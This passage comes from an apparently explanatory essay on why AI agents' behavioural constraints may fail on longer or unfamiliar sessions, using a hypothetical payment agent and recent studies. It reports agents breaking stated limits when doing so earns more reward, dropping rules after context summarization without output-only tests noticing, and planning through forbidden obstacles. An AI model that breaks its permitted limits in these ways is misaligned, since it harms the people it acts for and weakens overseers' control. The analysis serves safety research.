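Kraus and colleagues tested these formats by training small transformers on strings of length up to 30 and testing them on lengths up to 60. On parity, the alternating format worked well at twice the training length, while a standard chain of thought failed. On rearrangements of five items, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding a record of changes improved the results. They reported the three best runs for each format, chosen partly for their performance on longer strings, so a typical run would probably do worse.

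Signposts also helped three pretrained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, when the prompt included five worked examples with signposts. In a separate test, the models had to give a variable's final value without writing out any steps. They did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, as in "1 -> 0", although someone has to run the code first to write those comments.

### The same rule in an easier format

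The format of a log can matter in the same way as the format of a model's working. In the earlier example of an alarm with a trigger and a reset, a checker normally has to find the latest event. But if the log contains a trigger only when the alarm is off and a reset only when it is on, the checker can instead count events, because the alarm is on exactly when there has been one more trigger than reset.

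Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, trained a transformer to decide whether a plan was valid, given a starting state, a list of actions and a goal. The training plans had 11 to 100 actions, and the test plans had 101 to 200. In one problem, actions add coloured balls to bags or remove them. The transformer generalized well when every action had to change something, but when the plan could also add a colour that was already in the bag, accuracy fell as plans got longer.

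The contrast was sharper on Lights Out, a puzzle on a 5 × 5 grid in which pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours. In the usual description, each light's state depends on whether an odd or even number of presses has affected it, and the network scored at chance on long plans. Sarrof and colleagues then described the same puzzle differently, replacing each press with separate actions that specify the current states of the affected lights. A corner light needs eight such actions, because it and its two neighbours can each be on or off. With this description, the network generalized perfectly.

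### Written steps in practice

Writing more does not help by itself. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on problems with 5 to 50 sequential steps, including tracking positions and following symbolic pointers. Requiring the models to write out the full state at each step did not increase the number of steps they could handle. This is compatible with the gains from signposts, because signposts make the written record easier to search, not just longer.

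Chapra and colleagues also found that 14.5% of correct answers followed reasoning that contained an error. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that a model applied the rule at every step, even when the model shows its reasoning.

Adding recurrence to a language model avoids some of the searching. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a model that updates a compact state as it reads, instead of building a long record. On parity and variable assignment, it generalized to longer inputs better than the same base model with a chain of thought. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) reports that recurrence improved state tracking on longer inputs far more than enlarging an ordinary transformer did. The improvement depended on a suitable representation of the operations and positions, and accuracy still fell close to chance on much longer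 sequences.

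## Carrying the results over to behavioural constraints

Many rules for deployed models depend on the order of events. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, may need permission before it spends money, or may have to stop using a service once the user withdraws consent. A behavioural constraint of this kind can come from training, from instructions in the prompt, or from both. A short argument connects it to the experiments on formal languages:

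1. A constraint is a rule over sequences of events. A session is a string of messages, tool calls and results, and the constraint permits some strings and forbids others.
2. Training covers a limited range of sequences.
3. Outside that range, many different behaviours fit the training data equally well, so the model's inductive bias decides which one appears.

A good record within the range therefore does not show that the constraint holds beyond it.

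The first premise is exactly true of some constraints, though no automaton captures one like "treat customers fairly". Yang and colleagues list agent workflows among the practical uses of their theory, because an agent that tracks its environment and picks the next action is in effect simulating a finite-state automaton. The second premise is true of any finite training set, but nobody can say precisely where a large language model's range ends. A session can be unusual in its length, the order of its events, the gaps between them or the task. Reizinger and colleagues proved the third premise for prompts with zero or very low probability.

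A constraint may still hold in longer sessions. LSTMs trained on strings of up to 40 symbols have followed several regular rules perfectly up to length 500. But in-range results are not enough to justify confidence that it will hold. That requires either a prediction based on the architecture and the rule or tests outside the range.

### An illustration: three rules for a payment agent

A hypothetical agent pays one supplier's invoices. Its log records edits to the payment details, a manager's approvals, payments, and many unrelated events. The manager can also bar the supplier permanently. The table lists three rules and what the earlier results predict for networks that answer without writing out any steps.

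| Rule | Memory needed | Transformer | Mamba | LSTM or DeltaProduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once barred, never pay | one-way latch | should extend to longer logs | can express it | can express it |
| Pay only if approval came after the last edit | flip-flop | likely to make errors on longer or unusual logs | can express it | can express it |
| Every third payment needs review | counting modulo 3 | likely to fail beyond the number of payments seen in training | cannot express it at every length | can express it |

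For the first rule, a transformer only has to check that the log contains no "bar" event, which takes one line of C-RASP. This prediction still needs to be tested, because the transformers trained for *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* eventually failed even on r-trivial problems.

In the approval rule, an approval sets one bit and an edit clears it. No C-RASP program can compute this flip-flop, so a model will probably make occasional errors rather than collapse suddenly.

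The third rule requires counting in cycles, so a transformer is likely to fail on it as it does on parity. A periodic positional encoding doesn't help, because unrelated events come between the payments. In exact arithmetic, Mamba cannot express a cycle of three even with negative eigenvalues. An LSTM or DeltaProduct can, but it still has to learn the solution in training.

A language model that writes out its reasoning could note the state after every event, which would change these predictions. The third rule would probably still be the riskiest, because frontier models did well on StateBench's r-trivial and aperiodic problems but not on its soluble ones.

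As with the alarm log, recording only real changes would make the approval rule easier for a transformer. If the software writes "granted" only when no approval is in force, and "lapsed" only when an edit cancels one, the agent is allowed to pay exactly when "granted" has appeared one more time than "lapsed".

### A shortcut that fits the training data

If edits and approvals always alternated in training, starting with an edit, a simpler rule would fit every log: pay if there have been at least as many approvals as edits.

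| Log | Correct decision | Decision from counting |
|---|---|---|
| edit, approve | pay | pay |
| edit, approve, edit | refuse | refuse |
| edit, approve, edit, approve | pay | pay |
| edit, approve, approve, edit | refuse | pay |
| edit, edit, approve | pay | refuse |

The last two logs are no longer than the third. In the fourth, two managers approve the same version before someone changes it, so an agent that counts edits and approvals would pay on an outdated approval. Longer tests in which edits and approvals alternate would never expose this mistake. A transformer might well learn to count, since counting is easier for it than finding the latest event.

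A useful test therefore compares pairs of logs that differ in one respect and require opposite decisions:

| Rule | What to vary | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Once barred, never pay | number of events since the bar | the same log without the bar |
| Approval after the last edit | gap since the last edit or approval, and how many came before | the same log with the last edit and last approval swapped |
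| Every third payment | number of payments, with the log's length held fixed | a log where review is due, and the same log with one payment removed |

Pairs of logs prevent a careless strategy from scoring well. An agent that always refuses to pay never breaks the first two rules, and one that never asks for review is right about two payments in three. Swapping the last edit and approval leaves the number of edits and approvals unchanged, so an agent that only counts them must get one log of the pair wrong.

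An agent that broke a rule in 1% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials without an error. So 300 clean trials on logs of up to 50 events are good evidence that the error rate on such logs is below about 1%, but they don't put a limit on the error rate for logs of 500 events.

### A safe learner beyond its training length

The most direct evidence on length comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards and, in this case, costs. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that adapt to a new environment using only the record of their earlier attempts, without changing their weights. In one environment, the agent moves around a grid where it can see neither the goal nor the hazards, so it has to infer both from the rewards and costs in its record. Each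 hazard it steps on adds to the cost.

One agent trained on records of 300 steps, or about 10 episodes, and another trained on records of 1,500 steps, or about 50 episodes. Both then ran for 50 episodes, and each could see the latest 1,500 steps.

| Training context | Return at episode 10 | Cost at episode 10 | Return at episode 50 | Cost at episode 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 steps | 0.834 | 1.148 | 0.532 | 4.664 |
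| 1,500 steps | 0.751 | 2.384 | 0.980 | 0.617 |

Anyone who had stopped testing at episode 10 would have chosen the first agent, which was safer and more successful up to that point. By episode 50, its cost was more than seven times the other agent's.

Limiting the input to the trained length did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, a simulated robot trained on 1,500-step records, or about 20 episodes, ran for 100 episodes with the same 1,500-step window. Its average cost rose from 1.7 at episode 20 to 11.5 at episode 100, and its return fell by almost half. This may be because the window eventually held only late episodes, without the early exploration that training records included.

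These results support the general argument but not the predictions for particular classes of rule. The constraint was a budget for total cost, not an exact rule about the order of events. In the main experiments, budgets on the grid ranged from 1 to 15, so a cost of 4.66 would exceed some of them but not others. The return fell along with safety, which suggests that the whole skill deteriorated, not just adherence to the constraint. The error bars cover repeated runs of the trained agents, not repeated training.

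### Does safety transfer to new tasks?

An agent may also face a task that was absent from training. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that safe behaviour is harder to transfer than skill because it depends on the task in a more complicated way. For example, a small change in a drone's destination may barely change the direct route but require a completely different route around a restricted area.

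They make this precise with the Lipschitz constant of a mapping, the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A mapping with a large constant is generally harder to learn from examples. Here the input is a task and the output is the best controller for it. They study linear systems of the form

xₜ₊₁ = Axₜ + Buₜ + Dwₜ

where x is the state, u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. The ordinary controller K performs best on average under random disturbances, while the safe controller performs best under the worst ones. Under three technical conditions, they prove that

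Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ · (2 + 4‖B‖² · ‖R⁻¹‖)) · Lip(K_ordinary)

Here R sets the penalty for strong actions, and α, which is at most 1, describes how well the matrices line up. If α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ are all 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). This is about 17 when ‖A‖ is 0.01 and 1.7 when ‖A‖ is 0.1. When ‖A‖ is 0.2, it is only 0.8, and the theorem no longer establishes any gap. The large guaranteed gaps are therefore for systems whose state shrinks almost to zero in one step when no action is taken. In simulations, however, the safe controller had the larger estimated constant even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

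They also trained agents to imitate a safe teacher or an ordinary one, and measured how far the agents' actions were from the teacher's.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear control | ordinary | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | avoids banned regions | 0.6 | 145 |
| Simulated quadcopter | withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
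| Simulated quadcopter | ordinary | 0.3 | 25 |
| Customer records, language model | safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Customer records, language model | ordinary | 15.8 | 16.9 |

In the last setting, a Llama model with one billion parameters imitated GPT-5.2, which was prompted either with or without safety requirements, such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The two versions of the Llama model had similar errors on familiar tasks, but only the version that imitated GPT-5.2 with safety requirements became clearly worse on new tasks.

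An agent can depart from its teacher's route and still avoid every banned region, so imitation error does not measure how often agents violate the constraint. The experiments also cover only imitation. Agents that learn from the consequences of their own actions might do better, and some evidence suggests that they do.

### Training that did transfer

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, trained a four-billion-parameter language model to complete tasks using local computation and a limited number of external requests. The instructions stated the limit, but the software did not enforce it. One version received a reward only for its work, while another lost a point of reward if it broke a rule at any time during the task.

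| | Before training | Reward for work only | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permission: broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Narrow permission: finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Wide permission: made lawful use of the larger allowance | 68.8% | 100% | 93.8% |

The last row shows that the penalty did more than make the model generally cautious. In one pair of tasks that differed only in what the instructions allowed, the model made 9 external requests under the narrow permission and 17 under the wide one.

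What the model learned also carried over to rules much like the approval rule in the payment example. In a set of release tasks, the model could publish its work only with evidence that was valid for the current requirements, which changed during the task. The version trained with the penalty finished 89.1% of 32 new tasks without a violation, compared with 53.1% for the version trained only on work. When granting an approval created new requirements, the figures were 62.5% and 27.1%. Neither version had seen release tasks in training.

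This is strong evidence against the view that constraints never transfer. The comparison somewhat overstates the penalty's benefit, because training on work alone had made violations more common. Even with the penalty, the model failed to finish more than a third of the hardest tasks without a violation. These tests also changed the kind of rule and the setting, but did not extend a session to many times its trained length.

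In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) found broader transfer from less specific training. They trained another four-billion-parameter model on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 requirements written by experts. A separate model judged each answer, and the reward was the share of requirements the answer met. The table gives results on two outside benchmarks not used in training.

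| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge, keeping to earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |

The largest gain, 22.1 points, was in keeping to instructions over several turns of conversation, even though every training prompt had a single turn. Mehta and colleagues suggest that the same skill is used to follow 20 requirements in one prompt and 20 that accumulate over a conversation. They trained only one model this way, so the exact gains are uncertain. The trained model still failed more than half of the tests in the last row. General training can make a model much better at following constraints, but it doesn't ensure that the model will follow a particular one every time.

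### When the prompt states the rule

The argument from formal languages seems weaker when the prompt contains the rule. A network trained only on strings has to infer the rule from them, whereas a language model can be told to "pay only if approval came after the last edit". The model then knows which rule applies, but it must still work out the current state and act on it, and training gives it these abilities only over some range of inputs.

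Models do not always keep following a rule that remains in the context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models. Early in each session, the model read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as including an incident number in every reply, and five prohibited something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, which gave the model a chance to break all eight.

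Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 but only 33% at turn 16. It included the incident number every time. Of the three other models with results for individual rules, two showed the same contrast and Gemma 4 31B hardly ever broke a rule. Repeating the rules during the session restored compliance.

A weakness in state tracking cannot easily explain this. A permanent ban on bullet points is a latch, the easiest class, and the sessions reached only about 35,000 tokens, far below the models' limits. Gamage blames diluted attention, but his own control suggests that length is at most part of the cause. He compared long descriptions of cloud-computing tools with neutral text of similar length, and in the two models he tested this way, the content accounted for 62% to 100% of the added violations. The difference between the two kinds of rule may also arise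 because every earlier reply with the incident number is an example to copy, while a ban leaves no visible example. His rules concerned style, so the rates may not apply to rules about money or private data.

In other experiments, agents obeyed more serious limits as long as they could read them. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) compared ways of handling sessions that outgrow a model's context window. Software usually replaces the older text with a summary, a step called compaction. It reports no violations when the full context or a faithful summary kept the limits, and violations in 87% of cases when the summary left them out.

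Summaries do leave such limits out. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three frontier models on long programming and research tasks. On one benchmark, the first summary dropped about a third of the rules against cheating, on average, and each further summary dropped more. But for the two models with the largest context windows, task performance did not measurably depend on how early compaction began. The agents could recover most of the lost information from their files, but the rules had appeared only in the text that was summarized. A test that scores only the finished work would therefore not detect that the rules had been lost.

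Keeping the text of the rule isn't enough either. If a summary retained the approval rule and mentioned that a manager approved the payment, but omitted a later edit, the agent would apply the right rule to the wrong state. For an exact finite-state rule, the summary only has to include the rule and the automaton's current state. In the payment example, the state consists of whether an approval is in force, whether the supplier is barred, and the remainder of the payment count.

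### When the agent knows the rule and breaks it

Many violations have causes other than lost state. In *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote programs to control a robot, and its prompt forbade touching a certain obstacle. The model identified the obstacle and repeated the rule in its reasoning, but then planned a path straight through the obstacle.

Giving the model a library of skills made this worse when the obstacle was next to the target. GPT-6 Astra avoided a collision in 50.6% of those episodes without the library and 19.4% with it. Xu and colleagues explain that the skills came from scenes without obstacles, and that the model replayed them whenever they fitted the task. The constraint mainly influenced movements the model had to plan from scratch. This failure occurred outside the skills' training range, but a test of memory would not predict it.

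Incentives can also override a rule that the instructions state clearly. Shen's model exceeded its request allowance far more often after training that rewarded only work, because extra requests let it do more work. Even when only a quarter of the training tasks rewarded a violation, the model eventually committed profitable violations in 97.9% of attempts on one type of task. In conversation, ordinary social pressure can have a similar effect. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) tests whether a model that remembers a constraint keeps applying it as users press for accommodation.

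The meaning of a behavioural constraint can also be unclear. If someone corrects a typing error in an invoice after the manager approves it, two careful people could disagree about whether that counts as an edit.

These cases limit what formal-language tests can establish. An agent that cannot track approvals will not follow the approval rule reliably, but one that tracks them perfectly may still pay without approval. A tester can separate the possible causes by stopping a session just before a wrong payment and questioning a copy of it, so that the questions do not influence the original:

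| What the copy gets wrong | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the latest change counts as an edit | misjudged meaning | define the term and add examples |
| Whether an approval came after the last edit | lost state | record the state explicitly, or track it outside the model |
| Neither, but it still pays | competing incentives or low priority | change the reward, or block the action |

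The answers are only indirect evidence, since a direct question may prompt the model to look up something it had ignored while working.

### Checking exact rules outside the model

If a constraint has an exact automaton, the model does not have to be the only thing that enforces it. A few lines of ordinary code can follow the log and check every payment before it goes through:

```
edit:      approved = no
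approve:   approved = yes
bar:       barred = yes
pay:       block if approved = no or barred = yes
           block if count = 2 and there is no review
           otherwise allow, and set count = (count + 1) mod 3
```

The three variables have 12 possible combinations. Once the supplier is barred, the other two variables no longer matter, so seven states are enough. If the program receives the right events, it is as reliable after a million as after ten.

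*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested a similar division of labour on documents that describe a long series of swaps. A fixed text pattern identified the two items in each swap, and a separate program updated the state. Together they solved all 15 documents, taking a median of 0.26 milliseconds for 1,000 events. This was an easy case because every swap had the same wording. Free-form text may again require a language model to identify which events occurred.

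The rule's class determines how much damage a misread event does. If the checker misses an edit, the approval variable is wrong only until the next edit or approval overwrites it. If it misses a payment, the count is off, and every later review is due at the wrong time until another mistake happens to correct the count. A checker with a 1% chance of missing each payment has only a 37% chance of recording 100 payments without a miss. If the checker misses a bar, the error is permanent unless someone repeats the bar. The checker should therefore count payments from the bank's own records, and a bar should be a setting that it can look up at any time.

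*SafeHarness* shows how much an outside check can help when events are physical and measurements imprecise. Its software rejects any route that passes too close to the obstacle and makes the model plan another. It also chooses a safer angle for picking up and putting down objects. With GPT-6 Astra, collision avoidance rose from 34.4% to 91.9% over 320 episodes, and task success from 50.0% to 81.2%. The extra help with planning probably accounts for part of the gain. Some collisions remained, partly because the check relies on approximate positions and covers only some of the ways a movement can go wrong.

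A learned checker provides less assurance than an exact one. Kwon and colleagues' agents used a learned estimate of future cost to make risky actions less likely without forbidding them. Depending on the environment, between 1.3% and 25.8% of the agents' actions had a predicted cost above the remaining budget. Kwon and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee safety over a whole run.

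Vague constraints are harder to check this way, but many have an exact part. An automaton can't check "Spend the client's money responsibly", but it can check a spending limit and a required approval. These exact checks can be too strict or miss the point of the rule, so someone still has to judge the rest. The general argument still applies there, since a vague rule also has cases that training never covered, but it has no formal language class we could use to predict where the model will fail.

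A checker that can only block actions also cannot make an agent do something, such as send a receipt. The automaton can report that a payment went through without approval, but not what the agent should do next. As with prompts that break a rule, someone has to decide whether the agent should reverse the payment, ask for approval afterwards or stop.
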